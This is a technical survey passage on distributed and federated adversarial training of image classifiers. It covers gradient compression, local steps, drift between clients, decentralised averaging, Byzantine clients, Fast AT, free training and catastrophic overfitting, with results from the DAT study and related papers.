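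Much of this theory carries over to adversarial training if the workers use ordinary SGD. Every attack happens on one worker, so from the outside the workers are simply minimising Φ with slightly wrong gradients. Let V be the variance of the averaged, quantised gradient and L the smoothness constant of Φ. For learning rates up to 1/L, the standard argument gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\Phi(\theta_t)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2\Delta}{\eta T}+\eta L V+\varepsilon_{\text{inner}}^2$$

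Sampling and rounding errors average to zero, so they affect the bound only through the squared length of the step. Their term therefore has an extra factor of η and goes to zero as the learning rate does. V is also proportional to 1/M when the workers' errors are independent. Choosing η = √(2Δ/(LVT)) makes the first two terms fall as 1/√(MT), and only the attack's error remains.

With plain SGD, 8-bit quantisation would therefore slow training but would not create a floor. If sampling noise dominates the gradient, quantisation multiplies V by up to about 21, so the bound requires up to about 21 times as many updates.

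### Normalised steps and momentum

DAT's sampling floor comes from giving every layer a step of fixed length. Cutkosky and Mehta (2020), in *Momentum Improves Normalized SGD*, illustrate the problem using a single weight whose gradient is 0.1 in nine batches out of ten and −0.9 in the tenth. The average gradient is zero, so the weight should stay put. But if every step has the same length, the weight takes nine steps one way for every step the other way, and drifts by 0.8 of a step per update on average.

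Lowering the learning rate slows this drift but doesn't correct its direction. A larger batch corrects the direction because its average gradient is less likely to have the wrong sign when the true gradient is not zero, which is why earlier proofs needed a batch size of order T.

Momentum can also remove the floor. The optimiser normalises a running average of past gradients, which is less noisy than the latest gradient. Cutkosky and Mehta prove that, even with small batches, the average length of the gradient then falls as 1/T^(1/4), the same rate as for ordinary SGD. The weight on past gradients has to approach one as T grows, with a gap proportional to 1/√T.

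DAT keeps this weight at 0.9. By the same calculation, its running average contains about 23% as much sampling noise as a single gradient, as if the batch were 19 times larger. That lowers the floor considerably but does not remove it. *Increasing Batch Size Improves Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum* (Kamo and Iiduka, 2025) finds a similar limit without normalisation. With a constant learning rate and momentum weight, a constant batch size does not always minimise the expected gradient, whereas a growing one does.

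Momentum may also be why DAT can train with 8-bit gradients. If the rounding errors are independent, averaging over six workers reduces the quantiser's error variance from 20 times the squared length of a worker's gradient to about 3.3 times, and momentum then reduces it to about 0.17 times. The proof leaves out both effects.

*Error Feedback for Muon and Friends* (Gruntkowska, Tovmasyan and colleagues, 2025) probably comes closest to the theory DAT needs. It studies layerwise optimisers such as Muon, which adjusts each layer's update so that it has equal strength in all directions. The algorithm combines layerwise steps of fixed length with momentum, compressed gradients and error feedback. The average gradient length falls to zero as 1/T^(1/4), and the part due to sampling noise is proportional to 1/√n for n workers. This result allows compression only from the workers to the server. Another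 theorem in the paper covers compression in both directions, but for steps that scale with the length of the gradient.

In their experiments, a language model with 124 million parameters reached the same test loss with workers sending up to seven times less data. LAMB is outside this family because it uses Adam's per-parameter scaling. However, Yang You and colleagues note that LAMB becomes a form of signSGD when β₁ and β₂ are zero, and signSGD has the same difficulty. *Sign compression for Muon* (2026) reports that signSGD needs growing batches to converge unless error feedback or a randomised sign corrects its bias.

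These results make it possible to separate the floors that belong to DAT from those that a better proof would remove:

| Term that does not shrink with T | Where it comes from | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise in χ | the method: normalised steps | larger batches, or a momentum weight that approaches one |
| Separate term 2σ²/(MB) | the proof, which treats unbiased noise as bias | a sharper proof |
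| Quantisation error in χ | the method, though the proof ignores averaging over workers | more bits, or probably error feedback with stronger momentum |
| Separate term 4ω² | the proof, which treats unbiased rounding as bias | a sharper proof |
| Attack error | the method: wrong perturbations give wrong gradients on average | stronger attacks |

The attack's error is the only floor that would remain with plain SGD, as in the single-machine theorems.

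### Compressed min-max methods

A separate line of theory treats the minimiser and the maximiser symmetrically. It combines their variables into one vector z and defines F(z) as the minimiser's gradient followed by the negative of the maximiser's gradient. Finding a point where neither player can improve is then a variational inequality problem. Without constraints, this means finding a z where F(z) = 0.

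Beznosikov, Richtárik and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed Methods with Compressed Communication for Solving Variational Inequalities, with Theoretical Guarantees*, show that compression methods for ordinary minimisation can converge slowly or diverge on such problems. Their own algorithm for unbiased compressors, MASHA1, works like this:

1. All machines know the value of F at a shared reference point, and use it to take a trial step without communicating.
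2. Each machine computes its own part of F at the trial point, subtracts its value at the reference point, and sends the compressed difference to a server.
3. The server averages the differences and sends the result back, and every machine uses it to complete the step.
4. Once in a while, the machines move the reference point to the current position and exchange uncompressed values of F there.

Near a solution, the trial point and the reference point are close together, so the differences and the compression errors both become small, which removes the floor. But the saving in traffic is modest. For problems with the strongest form of convexity and concavity, traffic is multiplied by about √(1/M + 1/β), where M is the number of machines and β is the compression ratio. With six machines and fourfold compression, about 65% of the original traffic remains.

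Beznosikov and colleagues also cover some non-convex problems, but only under the Minty condition, which requires a solution z* such that −F(z) never points away from z* at any other point z. A loss with two separate valleys violates this, because gradient descent in one valley leads away from the solution in the other. Swapping two units in a layer changes a neural network's weights but not its function, so neural networks typically have many separate minima, and the condition is unrealistic for a ResNet-50.

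Related work also focuses on shared min-max variables. *A Distributed Training Algorithm of Generative Adversarial Networks with Quantized Gradients* (2020) corrects for the quantisation error twice in each update. *Similarity, Compression and Local Steps* (Beznosikov, Takáč and Gasnikov, 2023) combines compression with less frequent communication and uses similarities between the machines' data. Recent theorems on compression for general non-convex problems seem to cover only minimisation, so DAT's theorem may still be one of the few that cover compression for a non-convex min-max problem.

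That gap matters less for adversarial training than for GANs, because DAT's workers never have to synchronise their perturbations. Better theorems for DAT are more likely to come from work on compressed minimisation with inexact gradients.

The most useful result for DAT in the 2021 paper is an experiment. Beznosikov and colleagues adversarially trained ALBERT-large, a language model that reuses the same weights in several layers, on 16 cheap cloud machines with slow connections. They used LAMB, as DAT does, but with negative momentum, so their own theorems do not cover the experiment either. They compared four ways of sending gradients:

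| Gradients sent | Result after about 10,000 updates |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed | training loss below 2 |
| 8 bits for everything | failed to reach a competitive training loss |
| 8 bits for large arrays, small ones uncompressed | similar to uncompressed training, including on language tasks |
| PowerSGD, rank 8, small arrays uncompressed | similar training loss, slightly worse on language tasks |

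The small arrays held biases and normalisation parameters and made up at most 1% of the gradient. Leaving them uncompressed therefore added very little data, yet 8-bit compression succeeded only with this exception. The experiments did not test robustness, and a language model may behave differently from an image network. Still, DAT's quantiser, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, compresses small arrays too. Biases and batch-normalisation parameters are only about 0.2% of a ResNet-50's parameters, so sending them at full precision would add little communication. Doing so would test whether compressing them causes some of the 7.2 points of clean accuracy that DAT-PGD loses at 8 bits.

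## Can machines communicate less often, or keep their data to themselves?

Compression makes each message smaller, but workers can also save traffic by sending fewer messages. Instead of averaging gradients after every step, each worker trains alone for several steps, called local steps, and then the workers average their weights. In adversarial training, one round works like this:

1. All workers start from the same weights θ.
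2. Each worker draws a mini-batch from its own images, attacks it using its current weights, and updates those weights. It does this τ times without communicating.
3. The workers average their weights, and the average becomes the new θ. Workers with more images count for more in the average.

With τ = 1 and plain SGD, this gives the same result as averaging gradients. The weights take up as much space as the gradient, so τ local steps divide the traffic by τ. On DAT's slow network, ten local steps would cut communication to about 90 seconds per epoch, compared with 592 for 8-bit quantisation. DAT's results don't show how this would affect accuracy.

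Federated learning uses the same procedure to keep data private. Its workers, called clients, may be phones or hospitals that can't share their data, so they send only their model weights to a central server. Clients often have very different data, whereas the owner of a computing cluster can shuffle the images before handing them out.

### How local models drift apart

Suppose two workers train a single weight θ. Worker A's loss is θ²/2, which is lowest at 0, and worker B's is 2(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. Their average loss is lowest at θ = 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, training settles into a cycle that depends on the number of local steps:

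| Local steps τ | A before averaging | B before averaging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

With many local steps, each worker gets close to its own optimum before the weights are averaged. The average is then near 0.5, even though B's loss is steeper and should count for more. Further rounds don't help, but fewer local steps or a lower learning rate would. The distance between a worker's weights and the average is called client drift.

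### Why attacks can worsen the drift

An attacker who can shift each worker's optimum by up to 0.2 does the most damage by moving it away from the current θ, so between 0 and 1 the losses become (θ + 0.2)²/2 for A and 2(1.2 − θ)² for B. The best shared weight becomes 0.92. The two gradients still cancel there, but each has size 1.12, compared with 0.8 at the old optimum, so the workers start to move apart 40% faster after each averaging.

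Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, suggest another reason. Each client computes perturbations from its local weights, which have already drifted towards its own data, so the perturbations share that bias and training on them increases it. To test this, they trained five clients on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. Drift increased with the budget, and the same was true on CIFAR-10.

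### Experiments with federated adversarial training

The first study of federated adversarial training was by Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*. They divided three small image collections equally among 51 clients, all of which took part in every round. Half of the images in each mini-batch were perturbed with PGD. The table compares the results with training on a single machine:

| Data set | Clean, single machine | Clean, federated | Robust, single machine | Robust, federated |
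|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.15% | 99.09% | 92.76% | 90.92% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.33% | 88.67% | 80.35% | 69.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.20% | 70.29% | 38.58% | 35.59% |

Drift from long local training can't explain the 11-point loss on Fashion-MNIST, because those clients sent their weights after every mini-batch. With 64 images per client, each round used 3,264 images, about as many as a DAT step, so part of the loss may be the drop that large batches usually cause.

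Zizzo and colleagues also tried a more realistic data set of handwritten characters from 3,500 users, with three users training for one epoch in each round. Training failed to converge when they perturbed half or all of the images, but succeeded when they perturbed 10% for the first 200 rounds and 80% for the next 2,300. The model then had a clean accuracy of 72.3% and a robust accuracy of 33.7%, compared with 82.1% and 37.2% for training on a single machine. The single-machine run also had to start with a similarly small share of perturbed images, so federation was not the only cause of the instability. These robust accuracies overstate the models' robustness, since a stronger PGD attack with 40 restarts lowered them by 10 to 20%.

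Zhu and colleagues separated the effect of dividing the data from that of dividing it unevenly. They split CIFAR-10 among five clients in two ways. In the shuffled version, each client got a random fifth of the images. In the skewed version, each client got 92% of the images from each of two classes and 2% from every other class. In each of 100 rounds, the clients trained for ten epochs, or about 3,100 local steps. SVHN also had five clients, and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, had 20.

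| Data set | Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | single machine | 66.47% | 38.18% | 34.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | federated, shuffled | 69.35% | 37.43% | 33.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | federated, skewed | 57.45% | 32.58% | 29.20% |
| SVHN | single machine | 92.39% | 72.73% | 70.93% |
| SVHN | federated, shuffled | 93.52% | 72.24% | 70.08% |
| SVHN | federated, skewed | 91.24% | 68.87% | 66.54% |
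| CIFAR-100 | single machine | 35.81% | 18.64% | 15.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | federated, shuffled | 32.65% | 16.47% | 12.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | federated, skewed | 35.19% | 15.60% | 12.22% |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, taking hundreds or thousands of local steps lowered robust accuracy by less than a point as long as the data were shuffled. This is encouraging for a cluster like DAT's, where shuffling is easy. On CIFAR-100, however, most of the loss came simply from dividing the data among clients, perhaps because each had only 2,500 images.

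Averaging more often helped little when the data was skewed. Cutting the local epochs on CIFAR-10 from ten to one required ten times as much communication but raised accuracy under PGD only from 32.6% to 33.2%. But one epoch is still about 310 local steps, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with five or ten steps.

Robust accuracy on skewed CIFAR-10 also fell during training, ending 6.3 points below its peak with a training budget of 2/255, 11.2 below with 4/255 and 13.1 below with 8/255. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the growing differences between clients. Overfitting probably contributed too, because each client went through its 10,000 images 1,000 times, and long adversarial training reduces robust accuracy even on a single machine. Their single-machine run declined less, but it had five times as many images.

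Slack federated adversarial training (SFAT) averages the clients' models, giving more weight to the clients with the lowest loss on perturbed images. On skewed CIFAR-10, multiplying the weight of the lowest-loss client by 1.4 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 29.2% to 32.4% and clean accuracy from 57.5% to 63.4%. Multiplying it by 0.6 instead lowered accuracy under PGD from 32.6% to 24.4%.

SFAT clearly helps, but reduced drift is a doubtful explanation. In another experiment, five clients had unequal numbers of CIFAR-10 images, and Zhu and colleagues combined SFAT with FedProx, a method that penalises clients for moving far from the shared weights:

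| Method | Drift at the end of training | Accuracy under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28.5 | 31.5% |
| SFAT | 26.9 | 33.9% |
| FedProx | 16.5 | 31.9% |
| FedProx with SFAT | 11.1 | 35.2% |

FedProx alone reduced drift, the distance between the clients' weights, by 42% but gained only 0.4 points of robust accuracy. SFAT alone reduced drift by 6% but gained 2.4 points. Drift is therefore a poor predictor of how much robustness the clients lose.

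Other researchers change the data or the attack. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) describes giving every client part of a shared, class-balanced data set. This makes the clients' data more alike but requires some data that everyone may see. *SAFE* (2026), a study of brain-computer interfaces, uses FGSM, a single-step attack, because clients may have little computing power.

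### How many local steps does the theory allow?

Most of the theory concerns local stochastic gradient descent-ascent (local SGDA), which Deng and Mahdavi (2021), in *Local Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent*, introduced for general min-max problems. Worker i keeps its own copies uᵢ and vᵢ of the minimising and maximising variables and takes τ steps of the form

$$u_i \leftarrow u_i-\eta_u\nabla_u f_i(u_i,v_i),\qquad v_i \leftarrow v_i+\eta_v\nabla_v f_i(u_i,v_i)$$

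where fᵢ is the loss on its own data. The workers then average both variables. In one of Deng and Mahdavi's examples, a single perturbation applies to every input. In ordinary adversarial training, only the weights need averaging.

*Federated Minimax Optimization* (Sharma, Panda and colleagues, 2022) improved the analysis of local SGDA. Later papers proposed faster algorithms, including FESS-GDA in *Stochastic Smoothed Gradient Descent Ascent for Federated Minimax Optimization* (2023) and FedSGDA+ in *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Minimax Optimization in Federated Learning* (2023). In the table, n is the number of workers. As in the single-machine rates, r is the acceptable gradient length and κ is smoothness relative to strong concavity. All rows allow the loss to be non-convex in the minimising variables.

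| Algorithm | Assumption about the maximisation | Steps per worker | Communication rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local SGDA, first analysis | strongly concave | κ¹²/(nr⁶) | κ⁸/(n^(1/3)r⁴) |
| Local SGDA, improved analysis | strongly concave | κ⁴/(nr⁴) | κ³/r³ |
| FESS-GDA | strongly concave | κ²/(nr⁴) | κ/r² |
| Local SGDA+, a variant | concave | 1/(nr⁸) | 1/r⁷ |
| FedSGDA+ | concave | not compared here | 1/r⁶ |

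Dividing steps by rounds gives the number of local steps that each theorem allows. For the improved analysis of local SGDA, this is κ/(nr), or T^(1/4)/n^(3/4) for T total steps. With DAT's six workers and 12,500 steps, that is about three local steps, ignoring constants. *SAGDA* (2022) proves a rate of 1/√(nτR) for R rounds of τ local steps, so doubling τ halves the number of rounds within the range where the theorem applies. The number of rounds it needs grows only as 1/r², which by the same calculation allows about 46 local steps. The constants could change both figures a great deal, but the comparison shows how much the theory improved for the same problem.

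The attacker does not worsen the dependence on r. Sharma and colleagues note that their rates for strongly concave problems match the known rates for local SGD in ordinary minimisation. They assume that the workers' gradients differ from the average by a limited amount. *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization* (2025) calls such an assumption potentially unrealistic for federated learning and gives algorithms that don't need it. These algorithms also provably need fewer communication rounds than methods that communicate at every step, an advantage that earlier theory had not shown for local gradient descent-ascent. But this comparison covers only losses that are strongly convex in one variable and strongly concave in the other.

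Zhu and colleagues give a bound for federated adversarial training itself, assuming that the loss is strongly convex in the weights. Drift adds a term proportional to (τ − 1)², where τ is the number of local steps. This term is zero for one step and 81 times as large for ten steps as for two. Another term measures the extra loss from sharing a model, which is the lowest average loss of a shared model minus the average of the clients' own lowest losses. In the two-worker example, the attacker raises this difference from 0.20 to 0.34. Both terms shrink as training continues because the learning rate falls, whereas the constant rate in the example left a permanent error.

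### Averaging with neighbours

Machines can also train together without a server or an all-reduce. Cao, Rizk and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs*, study networks in which each machine exchanges weights only with its neighbours. In the version they call diffusion, every step has three parts:

1. Each machine attacks a mini-batch of its own images.
2. It takes a gradient step on the perturbed images.
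3. It replaces its weights with a weighted average of its own new weights and those of its neighbours.

In the consensus version, each machine averages the old weights, then subtracts the gradient it computed at its own old weights. In ordinary convex problems, diffusion stays stable at higher learning rates than consensus.

Communicating only with neighbours has the advantage of needing just one exchange per step, however large the network is. It does not necessarily reduce traffic, because a machine with two neighbours sends its weights twice per step, about as much data as in a ring all-reduce.

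Cao and colleagues prove a convergence theorem without assuming that the loss is concave in the perturbation. After N steps with learning rate η and perturbation budget ε, the average squared length of the gradient of a smoothed worst-case loss is at most of order 1/(ηN) + η + ε². The ε² term accounts for imperfect attacks, but the theorem makes no assumption about the quality of the attack. Training with a weak attack can also satisfy the bound, because all perturbations within a small budget are close together and give similar weight gradients, so satisfying it is little evidence of robustness.

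In their experiments, 30 machines trained on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10, each with its own part of the data. The table gives accuracy under PGD, with budgets as fractions of the full pixel range:

| Training | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Each machine alone | 75.42% | 15.91% |
| All data on one machine | 90.13% | 30.48% |
| Diffusion | 91.24% | 39.05% |
| Consensus | 91.84% | 42.22% |
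| Consensus, half the machines training on clean images | 88.79% | 29.26% |

Cooperation helps a great deal, but surprisingly it also beats a single machine with all the data. Cao and colleagues suggest that decentralised training finds flatter minima, and their plots of the loss around the final weights support this. However, their single-machine result on CIFAR-10 is weak. Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% under twenty-step PGD with a similar budget, though with a different network design. Cao and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks, which sometimes give little protection against PGD. A stronger single-machine baseline might remove the advantage.

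### How small are these experiments?

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has about 26 times as many images, each with 49 times as many pixel values at the usual size. The networks are also small. Zhu and colleagues used two convolutional networks of a few layers and a ResNet-18. Their test with the most clients had 455, training on photographs of celebrities, and the model reached only 22.2% accuracy under PGD. More recent experiments are not much larger. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) still uses CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For DAT, the most useful missing experiment is a ResNet-50 trained on shuffled ImageNet images with perhaps ten local steps per round.

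### Dishonest clients are a different problem

In federated learning, "adversarial" can also describe Byzantine clients, which sabotage training by sending false updates. Training a model to resist perturbed images does not protect against them. *Lorica* (2025) notes that most methods for federated adversarial training assume honest clients.

*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studies only this second problem, despite the similar name. Some clients, fewer than half, may send the server anything they like, but nobody perturbs the inputs. The server replaces averaging with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. This is difficult because an honest client with unusual data also looks like an outlier.

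Earlier theory assumed a fixed limit on how much honest gradients differ, and required the aggregation rule to be accurate enough for that limit. Toso and colleagues instead derive the differences from the data in linear and non-linear regression. They show that any fixed accuracy is enough if each client uses a large enough fresh batch in every round. More data cannot remove the error caused by real differences between honest clients. With the best rules, this error is proportional to the share of dishonest clients. The analysis does not cover local steps. If adversarial training makes honest gradients differ more, it could also make dishonest clients harder to detect.

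Zizzo and colleagues tested the two problems together on MNIST, with 24 of the 51 clients dishonest. One defence, Trimmed Mean, averages only the values near the median for each weight. The dishonest clients reduced its clean accuracy from 99.0% to 94.0% but halved its robust accuracy, from 92.8% to 46.2%, so checking only clean accuracy could miss most of the damage. Another defence, Krum, picks the single update closest to its neighbours. Against Krum, the dishonest clients sent updates that hid the model's gradients from PGD. The model appeared to have a robust accuracy of 82.0%, but this fell to 0.3% when the researchers rescaled the model's scores before running PGD.

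## How much time does distribution save, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Zhang and colleagues timed ImageNet training on one of their six-GPU machines and on all six. The table gives their times per epoch, along with the speed-ups and GPU-hours that follow from them:

| Training | GPUs | Seconds per epoch | Communication | Speed-up | GPU-hours per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one machine | 6 | 6,022 | none | – | 10.0 |
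| DAT-PGD | 36 | 1,960 | 898 s | 3.1 times | 19.6 |
| FGSM, one machine | 6 | 1,544 | none | – | 2.6 |
| DAT-FGSM | 36 | 1,109 | 859 s | 1.4 times | 11.1 |

With six times as many GPUs, PGD training runs about three times as fast, so it uses roughly twice as much GPU time. Training for 30 epochs takes 16 hours instead of 50 but uses 588 GPU-hours instead of 301. Distribution shortens FGSM training by less than four hours and more than quadruples its GPU time.

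The slow network accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. Without communication, an epoch of DAT-PGD would take 1,062 seconds, 5.7 times faster than on one machine. For DAT-FGSM, communication would limit the speed-up to 1.8 times even with infinitely fast GPUs. Runs without the layerwise rule were only about half a minute faster per epoch.

Subtracting communication time from the DAT-FGSM time leaves 250 seconds. That would be a 6.2-fold speed-up, slightly more than six machines should give. Perhaps some communication overlapped with computation, or the single machine lost time on something else, such as loading images.

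### On a fast network

On the NVLink cluster, communication took 15 seconds per epoch. If computing took as long as before, an epoch of DAT-PGD would take 1,077 seconds, and 30 epochs would take nine hours. That would be 5.6 times as fast as one machine, using only 7% more GPU time. The same calculation for DAT-FGSM gives 265 seconds per epoch, or 5.8 times as fast, but it relies on the doubtful figure of 250 seconds for computing.

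Zhang and colleagues don't report total times for this cluster, but they may have printed them in the wrong column. They list the data sent per step as 1,074 MB for DAT-PGD and 310 MB for DAT-FGSM. These amounts should be equal, because both methods send uncompressed gradients for the same network. If the numbers are instead seconds per epoch, they are close to the estimates above and would mean speed-ups of 5.6 and 5.0 times.

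### A cheaper attack on one machine

Fast AT, the FGSM training method of Wong and colleagues, takes 1,544 seconds per epoch on one machine, while DAT-PGD takes 1,960 seconds on six. Fast AT uses less than a seventh of the GPU time per epoch. It also has higher robust accuracy, at 40.78% against 38.45% under ten-step PGD and 37.18% against 36.04% under AutoAttack, but lower clean accuracy, at 58.99% against 63.75%.

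Switching from PGD to the attack that needs less computation makes training on one machine 3.9 times as fast, while keeping PGD and adding five machines makes it 3.1 times as fast. Zhang and colleagues don't make this comparison directly.

The choice between DAT-PGD and Fast AT depends partly on how often someone attacks the network. Fast AT would classify more images correctly only if more than about 67% of them were attacked, based on the PGD results, or 81%, based on AutoAttack. DAT-PGD is therefore better for a network that receives mostly clean images. On the fast cluster, it would also take less time per epoch than Fast AT on one machine, but it would use about four times as much GPU time.

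### "Free" adversarial training

A normal PGD attack wastes some of its work. Each backward pass runs through the whole network to reach the pixels, and it could compute the gradient for the weights along the way. The "free" adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues uses both gradients:

1. Add the current perturbation δ to a mini-batch of images.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradients for the weights and for the pixels.
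3. Update the weights with the first gradient. Move δ by ε times the sign of the second, and cut it back to the budget.
4. Do this m times on the same mini-batch, then keep δ as the starting perturbation for the next one.

Shafahi and colleagues also divide the number of passes through the data set by m, so the total computation is about the same as for ordinary training. On ImageNet, training took two days on one workstation with four P100 GPUs, and the model reached about 40% accuracy under PGD attacks.

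The drawbacks of free training are that each perturbation is one weight update out of date, and that the model trains on the same images several times in a row. Free training would also be hard to distribute over a slow network, because it updates the weights after every pass and the workers would have to exchange gradients each time. DAT-PGD makes five passes for each exchange, and DAT-FGSM makes two.

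### How Fast AT works

Wong and colleagues suspected that free training worked mainly because each attack started from a nonzero perturbation, so they went back to FGSM and gave it a random starting point. In Fast AT, the attack draws a random δ within the budget, takes one step of size 1.25ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips the result to the budget.

They tested several versions on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts:

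| Start of the attack | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 0.00% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 0.00% |

Wong and colleagues conclude that Fast AT is as effective as PGD training by comparing it with the original PGD network of Mądry and colleagues, which had a robust accuracy of 45.8%. But when they trained against seven-step PGD with their own faster recipe, they got 50.69%. In this comparison, which is the fairest, Fast AT's robust accuracy was about 4.6 points lower.

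Robustness that depends on such details might not be real, so they also checked it exactly on small networks trained on handwritten digits. With a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a verification program proved that 96.8% of the test digits were safe for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one.

On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, which are consumer GPUs, and ran free training on the same machine:

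| Method | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AT | 2/255 | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 4 | 2/255 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.2 |
| Fast AT | 4/255 | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 4 | 4/255 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.2 |

The times exaggerate the difference, because Fast AT used 16-bit arithmetic where possible and free training did not. With 16-bit arithmetic, free training would take 38.8 hours. Most of the remaining difference comes from training for fewer epochs. Fast AT trained for 15 epochs with two network passes per image, or 30 passes per image in total, while free training made 92. Fast AT also started with small images. An epoch took 20 minutes at first and 96 minutes at the end, so using large images throughout would have doubled the training time.

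Changing other parts of the training setup can save more time than changing the attack. On CIFAR-10, the original seven-step PGD training took 4,966 minutes on Wong and colleagues' hardware. With a different network, 16-bit arithmetic and a cyclic learning rate, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes. Replacing PGD with their one-step attack reduced the time to 6.3 minutes.

DAT also compares less favourably with the original Fast AT results on ImageNet than with Zhang and colleagues' version of Fast AT. Wong and colleagues' original network reached 43.43% accuracy, while Zhang and colleagues' version reached 40.78% under a weaker attack. Training the original network took about 49 GPU-hours on consumer cards, compared with 588 on data-centre cards for DAT-PGD. The two groups prepared their images differently, so the accuracies aren't strictly comparable, but the single-machine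 alternative may be stronger than Zhang and colleagues' results suggest.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two scores of 0.00% in the CIFAR-10 table are cases of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks while its accuracy under the training attack stays high or rises.

A single pixel shows how this can happen. Suppose the budget is 8 levels and the training attack always moves the pixel by exactly 8. The network can reduce its training loss by making the loss low at 8, even if the loss peaks at 4. FGSM jumps over the peak, but PGD finds it by taking smaller steps. This fits both failures in the table, because a step of 8 from zero and a step of 16 from any starting point always end at the edge of the budget.

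Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found that a collapsed network had low accuracy under FGSM for perturbations of 2 levels but high accuracy for 6. The network had fitted particular perturbation sizes instead of becoming robust throughout the box.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a collapse. During plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Saving the weights more often showed that most of the fall took only about 75 updates. Over one stretch of 100 updates, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

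Pan then varied the weights along a straight line from a robust network to a collapsed one. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while the network lost about 70% of its robustness. Reducing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back toward the robust network. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) offers another explanation, that the collapsing network forgets features that several classes share. The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns the weights and the other what the network has learned.

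The simplest precaution is to test the network regularly with PGD and stop when its robustness drops. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step attack on one mini-batch after each epoch. In the run that started its attacks at zero, this let them keep a network with 38.86% robust accuracy. But the test attack must be strong enough to detect a collapse. In Pan's experiment, robust accuracy under a three-step PGD attack was 86% after the network had collapsed.

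DAT-FGSM's final networks had not collapsed, since they kept 36% accuracy under AutoAttack. Stopping early and using a small budget probably both helped.

### Preventing the collapse

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) add a penalty when loss gradients at nearby points within the perturbation budget differ in direction. This keeps the loss closer to linear, as one-step attacks require. The penalty prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10, but it takes a lot of computation.

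Teymourian and colleagues get similar information with very little extra computation by comparing the pixel gradient at the start of the attack with the one at the perturbed image. Training already computes the first, and the second needs only a slightly longer backward pass. In one run, the directions of the two gradients began to diverge about 50 updates before the network's accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

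SORA also uses these gradients to choose the step size. If the slope of the loss along the attack direction is 10 at the start and 6 after a step of 2 levels, and it keeps falling at the same rate, it will reach zero after 5 levels, where the loss is highest. In general, the best step is α₀/(1 − r), where α₀ is the trial step and r is the slope after it divided by the slope before it. SORA estimates r from earlier batches and gives each pixel value a random step size up to the estimated best step, so that the network cannot fit one perturbation size.

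Pan's remedy lets the collapse begin and then reverses it. The training program keeps a running average of the weights, which changes too slowly to follow a sudden collapse. When robust accuracy on held-out images falls too far, the program replaces the current weights with the average. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) had already argued that Fast AT succeeds by keeping its robustness when catastrophic overfitting occurs, not by avoiding it.

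The base method Pan used collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without resets and in none with them. With resets, it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. But resetting doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the average also drifts towards the collapsed network. Pan's base method prevents this with penalties that require an extra forward pass for each update.

Both remedies should be easy to add to DAT-FGSM. Each worker could compute the gradient comparison on its own images and send a single number, and could keep its own copy of the average weights. Nobody has shown whether they work with DAT's large batches, where one update uses 24 times as many images as in Pan's experiments.

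### Fast adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

Newer one-step methods have caught up with PGD training on small images. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods using the same type of network, 100 epochs and a batch of 128. Some of their results, with the standard deviation over three runs, are:

| Method | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Minutes | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | Minutes |
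|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 117 | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 476 |
| Fast AT | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 32 | 16.33 ± 0.67% | 135 |
| Free training | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 33 | 13.51 ± 0.12% | 138 |
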